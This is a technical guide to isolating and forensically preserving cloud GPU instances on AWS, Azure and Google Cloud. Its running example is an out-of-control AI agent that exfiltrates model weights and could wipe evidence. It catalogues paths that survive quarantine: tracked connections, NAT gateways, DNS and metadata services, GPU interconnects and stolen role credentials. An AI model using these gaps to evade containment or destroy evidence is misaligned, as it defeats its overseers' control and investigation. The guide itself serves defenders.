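# Quarantining a cloud instance while preserving memory and disk evidence

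## What a running cloud instance holds, and what destroys it

Quarantining a cloud instance means cutting a rented server off from the network without deleting it, so that responders can copy its disks and memory before anything erases them. Companies do this when an intruder has taken over one of their machines. Responders can do the same for a machine running an AI system that is out of control, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software) that has started attacking other computers. Terminating (deleting) the instance is a quicker way to stop the activity, but it erases the instance's memory and usually some of its disks, which may hold the only record of what happened.

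### The parts of an instance

An instance is a server rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Most instances are virtual machines, called guests, that run on the provider's physical servers, called hosts. A program on each host, the hypervisor, runs the guests and divides the host's processors and memory among them. The hypervisor can normally read a guest's memory, though some processors can now encrypt that memory to prevent this. A few instances are whole physical servers ("bare metal"), where the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware.

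Customers manage their instances through the control plane, the provider's interface for starting, stopping and copying instances and changing their network connections. Control-plane commands do not require logging in to the guest operating system, so they still work after an intruder has locked administrators out of it.

A running instance keeps data in four kinds of store:

- Main memory holds whatever the processors are working on.
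- Accelerator memory is separate memory on a GPU or similar chip, and AI models run from it.
- A network disk looks like an ordinary drive to the guest, but the data sits on other machines that the provider runs. Amazon's name for one is an EBS volume.
- A local disk is a drive inside the host. Amazon calls this "instance store" and Google calls it "Local SSD". It is fast, and the customer can lose its contents simply by stopping the instance.

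This section uses Amazon's p5.48xlarge, a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, as its example. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists 2,048 GiB of main memory (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), 640 GiB of accelerator memory at 80 GiB per GPU, and eight local disks of 3,800 GB each, or 30.4 TB in all. AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 P5 instances*, lists the same memory but puts each disk at 3.84 TB. The machine reaches its network disks over an 80-gigabit-per-second link. If the eight GPUs held only model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), they could fit roughly 340 billion at two bytes each. The newer p6-b300.48xlarge has twice the main memory and more than three times the accelerator memory.

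### What each store can tell an investigator

In *Hardening AWS Environments and Automating Incident Response for AWS Compromises* (2016), Krug, McCormack and colleagues counted disk and memory images among the most informative evidence an investigator can collect. A disk may hold the machine's own logs, copies of malware, or web application code where the attacker has inserted a back door. Memory can contain malware that was never written to disk, commands typed into a shell, and programs that a rootkit (software for concealing other software) has hidden from the operating system. Krug and colleagues had ordinary servers in mind, but a machine that runs an AI system holds more both on disk and in memory.

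| Store | What it can hold when an AI system runs | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network disk | Operating system, installed software, agent code, saved weights, system and application logs | What did someone install or change? How would the intruder or agent survive a restart? |
| Local disk | Working copies of weights, training checkpoints, datasets, temporary files, agent transcripts | Which model files were on the machine? What did the workload produce? |
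| Main memory | Running programs, open connections, credentials, encryption keys, transcript text not yet written to disk | What was running at that moment, and which computers was it talking to? What else could it unlock? |
| Accelerator memory | The weights in use, intermediate results for the requests in progress | Which model was really running, and does it match the files on disk? |
| Provider's logs, outside the instance | Control-plane calls, records of network traffic | What did someone do with the account's credentials? Where did data go? |

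The table lists saved weights separately from weights in use because the two can differ. A training run continually changes the weights in accelerator memory but writes them to disk only at intervals. The last few steps of an agent transcript, the record of what the model read, wrote and did, may also exist only in main memory when the responder arrives.

Stolen credentials can spread an incident from one machine to many. Krug and colleagues explain that an Amazon customer can attach a role to an instance, which then receives temporary credentials with that role's permissions. Anyone who controls the guest can use those credentials. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of control-plane calls, records each call's time, source address and parameters, and the identity used to make it. After a credential theft, this log could be the only evidence of what the thief did. It doesn't record activity that happens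 purely inside the guest, such as an agent editing local files.

If the guest encrypts a disk itself and keeps the key only in memory, even a perfect copy of that disk is unreadable once the memory is lost. *Acquiring Memory*, a set of 2026 course slides from samsclass.info, lists keys and credentials among the contents of main memory and tells students not to reboot before copying it.

### The order of volatility

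Some of this evidence lasts for months and some of it for less than a second. Volatile evidence is whatever disappears when power or execution ends. The standard advice on the subject dates from Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 3227. They advise collecting the most perishable material first, and give this example order for a typical system:

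1. processor registers and cache
2. routing table, ARP cache (a list of neighbouring machines' hardware addresses), process table, kernel statistics and main memory
3. temporary file systems
4. disk
5. remote logs and monitoring data
6. physical configuration and network layout
7. archival media

For a rented GPU server, the list should put accelerator memory beside main memory and split "disk" into local and network disks. In 2002 a disk kept its data when the machine was switched off, but a cloud server's local disk often does not. The local disks on the example machine, which can hold up to 30 TB of files, therefore belong closer to the volatile end of the list, while the network disks keep their old place. Remote logs also have to be set up in advance, so a customer who never turned on network traffic records has none to collect.

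Brezinski and Killalea also warn responders not to shut the machine down until they have finished collecting evidence, and not to trust the programs already on it. They add that disconnecting the machine can trigger a "deadman switch", a program that detects the loss of the network and wipes the evidence. This is one reason practitioners disagree about whether to isolate the machine or capture its memory first.

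The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers evidence in two publications. SP 800-86, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Grance, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), presents forensic technologies as aids to incident response and troubleshooting, and tells readers to consult management and lawyers before applying its practices. SP 800-61 is NIST's general guide to incidents. According to AWS's *Containment*, the 2012 edition of SP 800-61 made the need to preserve evidence one criterion for choosing how to contain an incident, alongside potential damage, service availability, and the time and resources required. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), no longer gives detailed procedures, which it says change too often and vary too much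 between technologies for a static publication to keep up with. It instead arranges its advice under six broad functions, and puts collecting evidence during an incident under Respond. AWS's own incident response guide (2025) still builds on the 2012 edition.

A responder who wants to know which command erases what therefore has to look in the providers' manuals.

### What survives each operation

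The table below builds on AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, which describes how a reboot, stop, hibernation and termination affect an instance that boots from a network disk. Hibernation writes main memory to disk and then powers the instance off. A freeze stops the instance's processors and leaves its memory in place.

| | Reboot | Stop | Hibernate | Freeze | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
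| Main memory | Lost | Lost | Saved to a file on the boot disk | Stays in place | Lost |
| Accelerator memory | Treat as lost | Lost | Amazon does not offer hibernation on GPU instances | Stays in place if the GPUs stay powered and assigned | Lost |
| Local disk | Survives | Lost | Lost | Survives | Lost |
| Boot disk (network) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost by default |
| Other network disks | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive by default |
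| Open connections | Broken | Broken | Usually dead on resumption | Stall until the other end gives up | Broken |
| Public address | Same | Changes unless reserved | Changes unless reserved | Same | Released |

The table's freeze column and accelerator row do not come from Amazon's documentation. The freeze column follows from the definition of a freeze, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not list a freeze among the operations or states they describe to customers. The accelerator row follows from what happens to the GPUs. For example, Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* describes how Google detaches them from a stopped instance.

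Stopping an instance destroys the contents of main memory and the local disks, and it also gives the guest operating system time to run shutdown scripts. According to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*, the control plane sends the guest the equivalent of a press on the power button, the guest shuts down its services, and the provider forces it off if it has not finished within a few minutes. Google allows most instances up to 120 seconds to shut down. Brezinski and Killalea warned that an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence, and two minutes is enough time for such a script to delete log files that would otherwise have survived on a network disk.

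Stopping an instance is riskier under automatic scaling, which keeps a set number of instances running. AWS notes that the scaling service treats any instance not in the running state as unhealthy and replaces it. A responder who stops an instance in a scaling group may lose it altogether unless they remove it from the group first.

Google Cloud offers more protection for data on local disks. A customer who stops or suspends an instance can choose to have the data on its Local SSDs moved to durable storage, although this feature is still in preview. Google's console misleadingly labels a stopped instance "TERMINATED" even though its disks are intact. The operation that destroys the instance is deletion.

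Hibernation looks like the ideal tool, since it is the one customer operation in the table that saves main memory. It has two weaknesses. The guest's own operating system does the saving, so a compromised system has to cooperate. And providers restrict it to small machines:

- On Amazon, a Linux instance must have less than 150 GiB of memory, and the customer needs an encrypted boot disk with room for the memory contents, as AWS's *Prerequisites for EC2 instance hibernation* specifies. The example machine has nearly fourteen times that much memory, and AWS rules out hibernation for every accelerated family in its list anyway.
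- Google's equivalent is called suspension. Google Cloud's *Suspend or resume a Compute Engine instance* excludes instances with GPUs, bare-metal instances, those with encrypted memory and those with more than 208 GB. A suspended instance also has a deadline: after 60 days Google moves it to the stopped state and the saved memory is gone.
- Microsoft sets the ceiling at 64 GB for general-purpose machines and 112 GB for certain GPU series. Microsoft names these as select sizes of the NVv4 and NVadsA10v5 series.

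None of the three would hibernate a machine like the p5.48xlarge. To preserve a large AI workload's memory, the customer has to copy it while the guest is still running or ask the provider for help.

Termination is the worst case for evidence, and its effects depend on settings the customer can change beforehand. By default, AWS deletes the boot disk and keeps the other network disks, but each disk has a setting that reverses this. AWS also offers termination protection, which blocks deletion through the console, command-line tool and API. According to Google Cloud, deleting an instance there removes it and all attached resources within a few seconds.

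On Amazon, a shutdown command run inside the guest normally stops the instance, but the customer may have configured it to terminate the instance instead, and an instance that boots from a local disk always terminates. Anything with administrator rights in the guest, including an AI agent, can therefore wipe main memory and the local disks with one ordinary command. If shutdown is set to terminate, the command also deletes the boot disk. The customer can correct that setting while the instance is running, which costs nothing and is worth doing at the first sign of trouble.

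### What the customer can do, and what only the provider can do

AWS (2025) says that Amazon manages security "of the cloud" and customers are responsible for security "in the cloud". In an incident, this split also determines what each party can do.

The customer can reach a running instance through the guest operating system or through the cloud's control plane. With administrator rights inside the guest, a responder can list open connections, read every mounted disk including the local ones, run a program that copies main memory, and query the GPUs through their driver. But someone else may control the guest, and Brezinski and Killalea caution that a rootkit can mislead even clean tools that the responder brings along. Control-plane commands avoid that problem because they act from outside the guest. The customer can use them to change the network rules around the instance, take a snapshot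 of each network disk (a copy of its contents at one moment), and stop, hibernate or terminate the machine. The control plane gives no direct view of memory, however. In 2016 Krug and colleagues complained that Amazon's customers could not take the full memory snapshot familiar from other virtual machines, and their own tool had to log in to the guest to copy memory.

Only the provider can act on the host and on the physical network. In principle, its staff can freeze a guest without notifying its operating system, read the guest's memory through the hypervisor, block its traffic at the host or at a switch, and keep the local drives from being wiped and reassigned to the next customer. A particular provider may not have built tools for this, or may not permit its staff to use them. The provider also lacks the guest's passwords and any keys the customer holds privately, and it may not know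 what the workload was supposed to be doing.

GPUs make it harder to freeze a guest from the host. NVIDIA supports suspending a guest from the host and restoring it later on GPUs that run its virtual GPU software. The uses it lists include pausing less important machines and saving a known state. Support varies with the hypervisor, software release and guest operating system. This is evidence that someone who controls the host can save the state of a GPU workload, but it does not establish that Amazon could do so for a guest with eight whole H100s.

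Customers have relatively more control over bare-metal instances because no hypervisor runs beneath them. Without one, the provider lacks its usual means of reading memory and pausing the processors, and is left mainly with control of the network, power and drives. Amazon sells some older GPU servers as bare metal, such as the g4dn.metal, but not the P5 family, so the example machine always has a hypervisor beneath it.

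## Cutting the instance off from the network

A customer can isolate an instance through the control plane while the guest keeps running and its memory stays in place. On Amazon, the usual tool is the security group, a set of rules for traffic entering and leaving an instance. A single command can replace an instance's groups with one that has no rules. But connections that are already open can survive the change, some of Amazon's own services stay reachable, and stolen credentials keep working from other machines. Each of these problems needs a separate step. The steps are the same whether the responder captures memory before or after isolating the machine.

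### The basic procedure on Amazon

Serverless Land's *EC2 Instance Isolation*, a sample workflow for Amazon customers, records the instance's details, turns on termination protection, switches the security group, detaches the instance from its scaling group, takes disk snapshots and tags the machine. It is safer to detach the instance before switching its group. An isolated machine can fail its health checks, and the scaling service may then terminate and replace it, which termination protection does not prevent. With that change, the steps before the snapshots are:

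1. Record the current settings: every network interface and its security groups, the subnet, addresses, role, tags, and any scaling group or load balancer. They show how the machine was exposed, and the responder needs them to undo the quarantine.
2. Turn on termination protection, and also stop protection, a separate setting that blocks stop commands from the control plane. Neither blocks a shutdown command that someone runs inside the guest.
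3. Detach the instance from its scaling group, which also removes it from the group's load balancer. If someone registered it with another load balancer by hand, remove it there too.
4. Create a new security group, delete its default outbound rule, and put it on every network interface in place of the existing groups.
5. Tag the instance as quarantined, so that colleagues leave it alone.

Small mistakes in the fourth step can leave the machine connected. Hewawasam points out in *AWS Incident Response* that adding an empty security group restricts nothing while the old groups remain, because Amazon allows any traffic that at least one group allows. A new group also isn't empty, because it starts with a rule that allows all outbound traffic. The security company Alert Logic tells responders to change the groups on all of an instance's network interfaces, which matters on a p5.48xlarge because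 it can have dozens.

AWS (2024) also describes isolation VPCs, separate private networks that a customer prepares in advance for compromised machines. Amazon can't move an existing instance into one, so the customer has to shut it down and relaunch it there. This makes an isolation VPC a poor choice when the evidence needed is in the machine's memory or on its local disks.

### Why open connections survive

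In connection tracking, Amazon keeps a table of the connections a security group has already allowed and lets their traffic through without checking the current rules. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, changing a rule does not immediately interrupt a tracked connection, which continues until it times out.

The timeout measures only idle time, so a connection in steady use never reaches it. For TCP, the protocol behind most web and remote-login sessions, the default is 350 seconds on most instances with Nitro v6, a recent generation of Amazon's server hardware. On all other instances, including the p5.48xlarge, it is 432,000 seconds (five days). Customers can reduce it to 60 seconds, but a program that sends a packet every 30 seconds will still keep its connection open. UDP, a simpler protocol, has timeouts of three minutes or less.

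Amazon leaves a TCP or UDP flow untracked if one rule allows that traffic for every address and another allows replies in the other direction for every address and port. An untracked flow stops as soon as the customer removes the rule that allowed it. AWS gives the example of a web server that accepts web traffic from anywhere but remote logins from only one address, with all outbound traffic allowed. Amazon tracks the logins but not the web connections. If a responder removes the inbound rules, visitors to the website lose their connections at once, while an intruder already logged in from the permitted address stays connected.

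Some connections are always tracked, whatever the rules. They include those through:

- NAT gateways, which let machines without public addresses reach the internet
- Network Load Balancers
- AWS PrivateLink, which gives private access to Amazon's services
- the endpoints of AWS Network Firewall, a separate filtering service

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent on a p5.48xlarge is uploading model weights to an outside server at 198.51.100.7. The instance has a public address, and its security group allows all outbound traffic but no inbound traffic except remote logins from the customer's office. Because no inbound rule admits replies from everywhere, Amazon uses its connection-tracking table to recognise the server's replies, so the upload is a tracked connection.

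At 10:00 the responder replaces the group with an empty one. The agent can no longer open ordinary new connections, but the upload continues. If the weights fill the GPUs' 640 GiB of memory (about 690 GB), sending them at one gigabit per second takes roughly an hour and a half. Unless the responder does more, the agent can finish the transfer from a machine that looks isolated in the console.

An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, describes how to end the upload in two steps. The responder first replaces the instance's groups with one that allows all traffic in both directions. This makes the upload untracked, because the rules alone now allow it. The responder then removes those rules, and the connection drops. Hewawasam suggests preparing both groups before any incident, so that the responder only has to swap one for the other.

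The first stage, though, briefly opens the machine to the whole internet and lifts any limits on its outbound traffic. It also fails if the upload runs through a NAT gateway, as it would on a server with no public address. Amazon tracks that connection regardless of the rules, so the responder has to block it at the subnet, the section of the customer's network that contains the instance.

### Blocking at the subnet

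The traffic rules for a subnet are called a network ACL (access control list). A network ACL doesn't track connections and checks every packet against its current rules. AWS confirms that existing connections break when someone adds a network ACL that blocks traffic in either direction. AWS applies the rules in order, so the responder has to put the new deny rule first.

The simplest version denies all traffic, which also disconnects every other machine in the subnet from the rest of the network. Outbound rules match a packet's destination, not its source, so the customer can't limit the rule to one instance but can limit it to one destination. In the example, an empty security group prevents new connections and a subnet rule against 198.51.100.7 ends the upload, while neighbouring machines lose only their access to that address. This works only if the responder knows every address the instance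 is connected to. Flow logs, Amazon's records of network traffic, can provide those addresses if the customer had already turned them on.

A network ACL also has no effect on traffic within the subnet, so the two-stage change is the better way to end an open connection between the suspect machine and another machine there. A responder who can't tell which connections exist should use both methods, applying the network ACL first so that the suspect machine is not briefly exposed to the internet.

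Customers can also remove the subnet's routes to outside networks. Hewawasam warns that this disconnects everything that shares those routes, and that the suspect machine can still reach others in its subnet. For traffic that passes through Network Firewall, AWS's *Using flow flush operations in Network Firewall* describes a command that clears existing flows from the firewall's table, so that the firewall applies the new rules to later packets.

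### The equivalents at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's network security group resembles Amazon's security group, but an empty one does not isolate an instance. Every group has default rules that allow traffic within the virtual network and out to the internet. The customer can't remove these rules but can override them with higher-priority deny rules.

Changes to Azure network security group rules normally affect only new connections. When the `flushConnection` setting is on, Azure also re-evaluates existing connections whenever the rules change. Microsoft's *NetworkSecurityGroupPropertiesFormat interface* adds that turning the setting on for the first time also triggers a re-evaluation. A responder can therefore add the deny rules and then enable the setting, without Amazon's temporary all-access stage.

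On Google Cloud, the customer defines deny rules at the network level and targets them at one instance. A new rule applies only to new connections, and an existing connection stays active as long as it carries at least one packet every ten minutes. Removing the instance's external address should end sessions that depend on it, but connections to other machines in the customer's network will continue. The responder also has to check when the deny rule is evaluated. Google Cloud's *Evaluation order for firewall policies and rules* shows that a network can be set to apply firewall policies before ordinary firewall rules. A policy that allows the traffic could then override the quarantine.

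| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Security group on each network interface | Network security group on an interface or subnet | Deny rules aimed at the instance |
| If the customer leaves the default rules alone | Inbound traffic blocked, outbound traffic allowed | Internal and outbound internet traffic allowed | Outbound traffic allowed |
| Open connections after a rule change | Tracked ones continue | Continue by default | Continue |
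| How to end them | Two-stage change or network ACL | `flushConnection` | Remove the address or route they use |
| Provider's name server and metadata service | Need separate controls | Need deny rules that name each service | Firewall rules can't block them |

Other providers behave differently. Huawei Cloud, for example, applies inbound rule changes to existing connections immediately but outbound rule changes only to new ones, according to *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*.

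### Amazon's containment runbook

Amazon automates much of this procedure with AWSSupport-ContainEC2Instance, a runbook (a set of scripted steps) that the customer starts from the control plane. AWS re:Post's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* describes it as a reversible network quarantine that leaves the instance running.

The runbook first checks that the instance still exists. If the instance belongs to a scaling group, the runbook puts it on standby, which keeps it in the group but out of service, and adjusts the group's minimum size. It then checks that the storage area in S3, Amazon's file storage service, is not open to the public, and saves the security group settings to a file there. Finally, it moves the instance to a temporary all-access security group and then to a containment security group, which blocks all traffic except any the responder has exempted.

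Two of the runbook's options need care. `DryRun` is on by default, so the runbook only reports what it would have done. A responder who doesn't turn it off may believe that the machine is isolated when nothing has changed. `CreateAMIBackup` makes an image of the instance, including its network disks. AWS describes this step in one place as coming before containment, but lists it after containment in the sequence of steps. More seriously, Amazon's ordinary command for making an image reboots the instance by default, which would erase main memory, and the runbook's documentation doesn't specify whether it prevents the reboot. To preserve memory, a responder should set `CreateAMIBackup` to false and copy the disks separately.

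In restore mode, the runbook reads the saved file and tries to put the original settings back. AWS warns that this can fail and leave the instance in an inconsistent state. If that happens, the runbook prints instructions for repairing it by hand. Restoring the settings is useful after a false alarm, but it would reconnect the intruder if the machine really is compromised.

The runbook's required permissions don't include changing network ACLs, load balancers or the customer's users and roles, so it can't block traffic at the subnet or revoke credentials. In the worked example, it would stop the direct upload but could leave an upload through a NAT gateway running.

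### Paths that ordinary rules leave open

An instance with an empty security group can still use some of the provider's services. According to AWS, security groups do not filter traffic to and from several services, including Amazon's name servers, instance metadata, the time service and Windows licensing.

Name servers translate names such as example.com into network addresses. They pass some queries on to servers elsewhere on the internet, so an instance that can still use them is not fully cut off. AWS (2024) advises blocking this traffic explicitly when a responder wants to prevent contact with outside machines. Network ACLs do not block it either, so customers have to use a separate product, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. According to AWS re:Post, customers attach this firewall to a whole private network. A strict rule will therefore also affect the other machines on that network.

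The metadata service gives an instance information about itself and, if the instance has a role, fresh credentials. AWS directs customers to the instance's metadata options, where they can switch the service off. Microsoft exempts its metadata service and DNS server from ordinary network rules, but customers can block them with deny rules that use the tags AzurePlatformIMDS and AzurePlatformDNS. Google lets an instance reach the metadata server regardless of firewall rules, and that server also answers DNS queries.

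Private endpoints let an instance use the provider's services without crossing the public internet. Amazon tracks connections through PrivateLink endpoints regardless of the security group rules, so these connections can stay open after the two-stage change. Each endpoint can have a policy that limits who may use it and for what, but the default policy grants full access.

Shared storage comes in several forms, and each needs a different control:

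- A shared file system uses ordinary network connections, so security groups apply to it, but an open connection can survive a rule change.
- For files in S3, AWS's *Source containment* describes storage policies that block a particular address or private endpoint.
- A network disk does not pass through security groups at all. Some Amazon disks can serve several instances at once, and the responder has to detach such a disk from the healthy machines to stop them from sharing data with the quarantined one.

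Management agents are programs in the guest that receive commands from the provider or a security company. Many of them connect outward, so an empty security group blocks new sessions but may leave the current one open. A serial console gives text access to the guest through the control plane and does not use the instance's network. Anyone with the right cloud permissions can still open one after the quarantine, so the responder should restrict those permissions.

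Security groups may not cut the fast links between GPU servers. The p5.48xlarge uses Elastic Fabric Adapter, Amazon's high-speed networking for groups of servers that work on one job. Security groups apply to these adapters, but AWS's page on connection tracking does not cover what happens to their open sessions. Other links bypass the ordinary network. In Amazon's P6e-GB200 systems, NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, joins GPUs that belong to different instances. Microsoft connects some of its GPU servers over InfiniBand, which is separate from the network that its security groups protect. If a suspect workload ran across several servers, it is safest to quarantine them all together.

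Isolating the instance does not stop the programs running on it. An AI agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere can't get further replies once its connection ends. But if the model runs on the instance's own GPUs, the agent can keep working offline and may change or delete files.

### Revoking credentials

An intruder who has copied the temporary credentials of an instance's role can use them from any computer that the account's policies allow. Changing the instance's network rules doesn't affect those copies.

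Hewawasam's containment checklist includes removing the role from the instance. This stops the instance from getting new credentials, but those already issued stay valid until they expire, which can take hours. AWS (2024) describes a policy that cancels them sooner by denying access to any temporary credential issued before a chosen time.

The responder should remove the role from the instance or turn off the metadata service before denying the older credentials. Otherwise, the guest can request a new credential after the cut-off and continue. Denying the older credentials also blocks other instances that use the same role until they obtain new ones.

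Deactivating a permanent access key is better than deleting it while the investigation continues because, according to AWS, a customer can reactivate a deactivated key but can't recover a deleted one. AWS says its companion runbook, AWSSupport-ContainIAMPrincipal, can contain a user or role and later try to restore it.

Microsoft and Google issue temporary credentials to instances too, through managed identities and service accounts. On those clouds the responder should remove the identity's permissions, since a copied credential may still work after the instance is quarantined. Other secrets on the machine, such as passwords for code repositories or keys for a hosted AI model, have to be revoked by whoever issued them.

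### Leaving a path for the capture tools

A responder who copies memory from inside the guest must still be able to connect to it. AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* recommends an isolation group that allows traffic only to and from specific addresses. The containment runbook accepts such exceptions as inputs. For example, a responder could allow logins on port 22 from one forensic workstation and allow no new outbound connections. The workstation could then retrieve the memory copy through the login session, because AWS automatically allows replies to permitted inbound connections.

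A network ACL needs more rules because it does not automatically allow replies. If the subnet blocks all other traffic, the responder needs one rule to let the workstation's packets in and another to let the replies out. A tool that saves its copy to S3 instead could use a private endpoint whose policy allows uploads only to the forensic account's storage. The tool should have its own short-lived credentials rather than use the suspect instance's role, and the responder should assume that anyone in control of the guest can steal those credentials.

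A rule for a single workstation also creates a tracked connection, and removing the rule won't end the connection. The responder should close the session first, then remove the rule and check for any remaining traffic.

### What the provider can do

AWS says its engineers can contain an instance for a customer who has authorised it. For customers named in abuse reports, AWS re:Post's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* recommends a restrictive security group and suggests considering stopping the instance, although that would erase its memory.

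When the customer is absent or hostile, the provider has to act alone. The published guides address customers, so the provider's options must be inferred mainly from how its servers work. A hostile customer can destroy the evidence with one command, so the provider should first block the account from stopping, deleting or changing the instance, and from deleting its disks. It should also prevent its own systems from shutting down the instance over an unpaid bill or a suspended account.

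The provider can then block the guest's traffic with a filter outside the guest. Google, for example, enforces its firewall rules regardless of the guest's operating system. A provider that controls this filtering can drop every packet from one guest without the guest's password or the customer's help. That includes packets on open connections and traffic to the name server and metadata service. If fast GPU links run outside this filter, the provider has to block them separately on the equipment that carries them.

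All of this assumes that the host is trustworthy. If the workload may have reached the host, it could have altered the software that filters traffic or reports on the guest's state. The provider then has to isolate the whole server at the network switch or another device that the host does not control. It also has to close the host's connections to storage and the provider's management systems, and revoke the host's credentials.

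Blocking traffic at the host's network card or switch will interrupt service for any other customers on that host. Moving their virtual machines to a healthy server would restore service, but it would change evidence on the original host and could spread the compromise if those machines are also affected. The provider may have to keep them in place until it has examined the host. Bare-metal instances have no hypervisor to filter traffic, so the provider has to block it at the network card or switch from the start.

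### Checking that isolation has worked

The responder should run these checks from outside the guest, since a compromised operating system can give false answers.

1. List every network interface on the instance through the control plane and confirm that each has only the containment group. Check also that the instance is still running, that the scaling group has not replaced it, and that both kinds of protection are on.
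2. Try to connect from a machine in the same subnet, from another subnet and from the internet. All three attempts should fail. Only the forensic workstation should get through, and only on the permitted port.
3. Search the flow logs for traffic after the time of isolation. AWS's *Flow log record examples* shows how each record marks traffic as accepted or rejected. Rejected records show that the block is working. An accepted record for anything except the capture path may mean that an old connection has survived. Records arrive some minutes late, so one quiet minute is not enough.
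4. Check the paths that flow logs omit. AWS's *Flow log limitations* excludes queries to Amazon's name server and traffic to the metadata service, among others. AWS's *How can I determine whether my DNS queries to the Amazon provided* (2019) suggests packet capture or Traffic Mirroring, which copies an instance's packets to another machine, to see the name queries. Mirroring does not copy metadata traffic, as AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* specifies, so confirm in the instance's settings that the metadata service is off.
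5. Search CloudTrail for calls made with the instance's role or any other credentials it held. Attempts after revocation should fail. A successful call means that a credential still works, even if the instance itself is fully isolated.

Amazon's flow logs have been able to include an instance's tags since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026). A customer who has enabled this can search for the quarantine tag directly. On Microsoft's cloud, customers who don't yet have traffic records need to set up virtual network flow logs. Illumio's *Support for NSG Flow Logs* (2026) reports that Microsoft stopped allowing new logs of the older type in June 2025 and will delete the existing ones in September 2027. On Google Cloud, the responder can turn on logging for the deny rule to record new connections it blocks, but needs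 separate traffic records to find old connections that are still open.

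## Copying the disks

The customer can snapshot an instance's network disks while the guest keeps running, whether or not the instance is quarantined. Provider snapshots don't cover local disks, so someone has to read those from inside the guest.

### How a snapshot works

When a customer requests a snapshot, the provider sets the point in time it will represent, then copies the disk's contents to separate storage in the background. According to AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots*, the snapshot includes only data written to the disk by the time of the request. It stays in a "pending" state until all of that data has reached S3, which can take several hours. The guest can keep using the disk in the meantime.

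Suppose a responder requests a snapshot at 10:00, and at 10:05 an AI agent overwrites part of its log that Amazon has not yet transferred. The snapshot will still contain the 10:00 version, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. Storage systems usually achieve this through copy-on-write, saving the old contents of a block (a small, fixed-size piece of the disk) before a new write replaces them. Microsoft's pricing for one type of snapshot reflects a similar design. Microsoft charges nothing extra for storage at first, because the snapshot refers to the source disk, and then charges for the old data it keeps as the source changes.

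In *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 1*, written for the training organisation SANS, Roddie-Fonseca estimates that copying a 1 TB physical drive over USB 3.0 takes 40 minutes at SSD speeds. She says cloud snapshots complete in seconds regardless of size, which is true of capturing the disk's state, but copying the data in the background can take much longer. Capturing the state matters most in an emergency, because an agent that deletes its files after the snapshot request can't remove them from the snapshot.

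The first snapshot of a disk contains every block written to it, and later ones add only the changes. AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* gives the example of a 200 GiB disk with 50 GiB of data, whose first snapshot takes up 50 GiB. The customer can restore the whole disk from a later snapshot, so a very small one is not a sign of failure. On Google Cloud, a snapshot's size can be zero if nothing has changed since the previous one. If the customer already makes daily backups, there is less data to transfer for the incident snapshot, and the older snapshots may show the disk as it was before the intrusion.

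A scheduled backup can delay the evidence copy. On Amazon, a second snapshot of the same disk makes no progress until the first one finishes, according to AWS re:Post. The second snapshot will still capture the disk as it was when the snapshot was requested, so the responder should request it immediately instead of waiting for the backup.

### Differences between the providers

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
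|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer can make a new disk from the snapshot | After the background copy finishes | Immediately for most disk types; Ultra Disk and Premium SSD v2 normally have to wait | Within minutes from an instant snapshot; after the upload from a standard one |
| If someone deletes the source disk | A completed snapshot survives | A completed snapshot survives | Standard snapshots survive, instant snapshots do not |
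| Several disks at one moment | Up to 128 disks on one instance | Restore points, with exceptions | A group of instant snapshots |

Google Cloud's instant snapshots are a poor way to store evidence because deleting a disk also deletes all its instant snapshots, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage instant snapshots*. Deleting an instance can therefore destroy both the boot disk and its instant snapshots. A responder can use an instant snapshot to capture the disk's state quickly, but should then create a standard snapshot from it.

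On Azure, enlarging an Ultra Disk or Premium SSD v2 disk causes any snapshots of it that are still copying in the background to fail, according to Microsoft's *Create an incremental snapshot for managed disks*. Anyone with permission to resize the disk could spoil the evidence this way, so the responder should restrict that permission before taking a snapshot.

Google's snapshots can also leave out deleted files. A deleted file's contents often stay on the disk until new data overwrites them, and investigators can sometimes recover them from this unallocated space. Google Cloud says that snapshots capture the parts of a disk that the guest has written to and not discarded, and that some file systems don't discard deleted files. Those files may still be recoverable from a snapshot. However, Roddie-Fonseca's *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 2* says that recovering deleted files from a Google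 snapshot is impossible because it captures only allocated space.

Discarding a block tells the storage system that the guest no longer needs its contents. Linux can discard blocks automatically after each deletion, or all at once with the `fstrim` command. Google recommends running `fstrim` before a snapshot to make the snapshot smaller and faster to create. This is sensible for a backup, but a responder should not do it because it removes deleted data that an investigator may want. An intruder with administrator rights can also run `fstrim`.

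### Crash-consistent and application-consistent copies

A running system holds some data in memory before writing it to disk, and a snapshot misses that data. Google Cloud calls a snapshot crash-consistent if it captures the disk as though the machine had crashed at that moment. For an application-consistent snapshot, the customer first pauses the application and lets the system write its pending data to disk.

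Restoring a crash-consistent copy usually involves replaying journals, the records that file systems and databases keep of recent changes. This is inconvenient for a company that wants its database back quickly. For evidence, though, crash-consistent copies have an advantage because they can be made without involving the guest.

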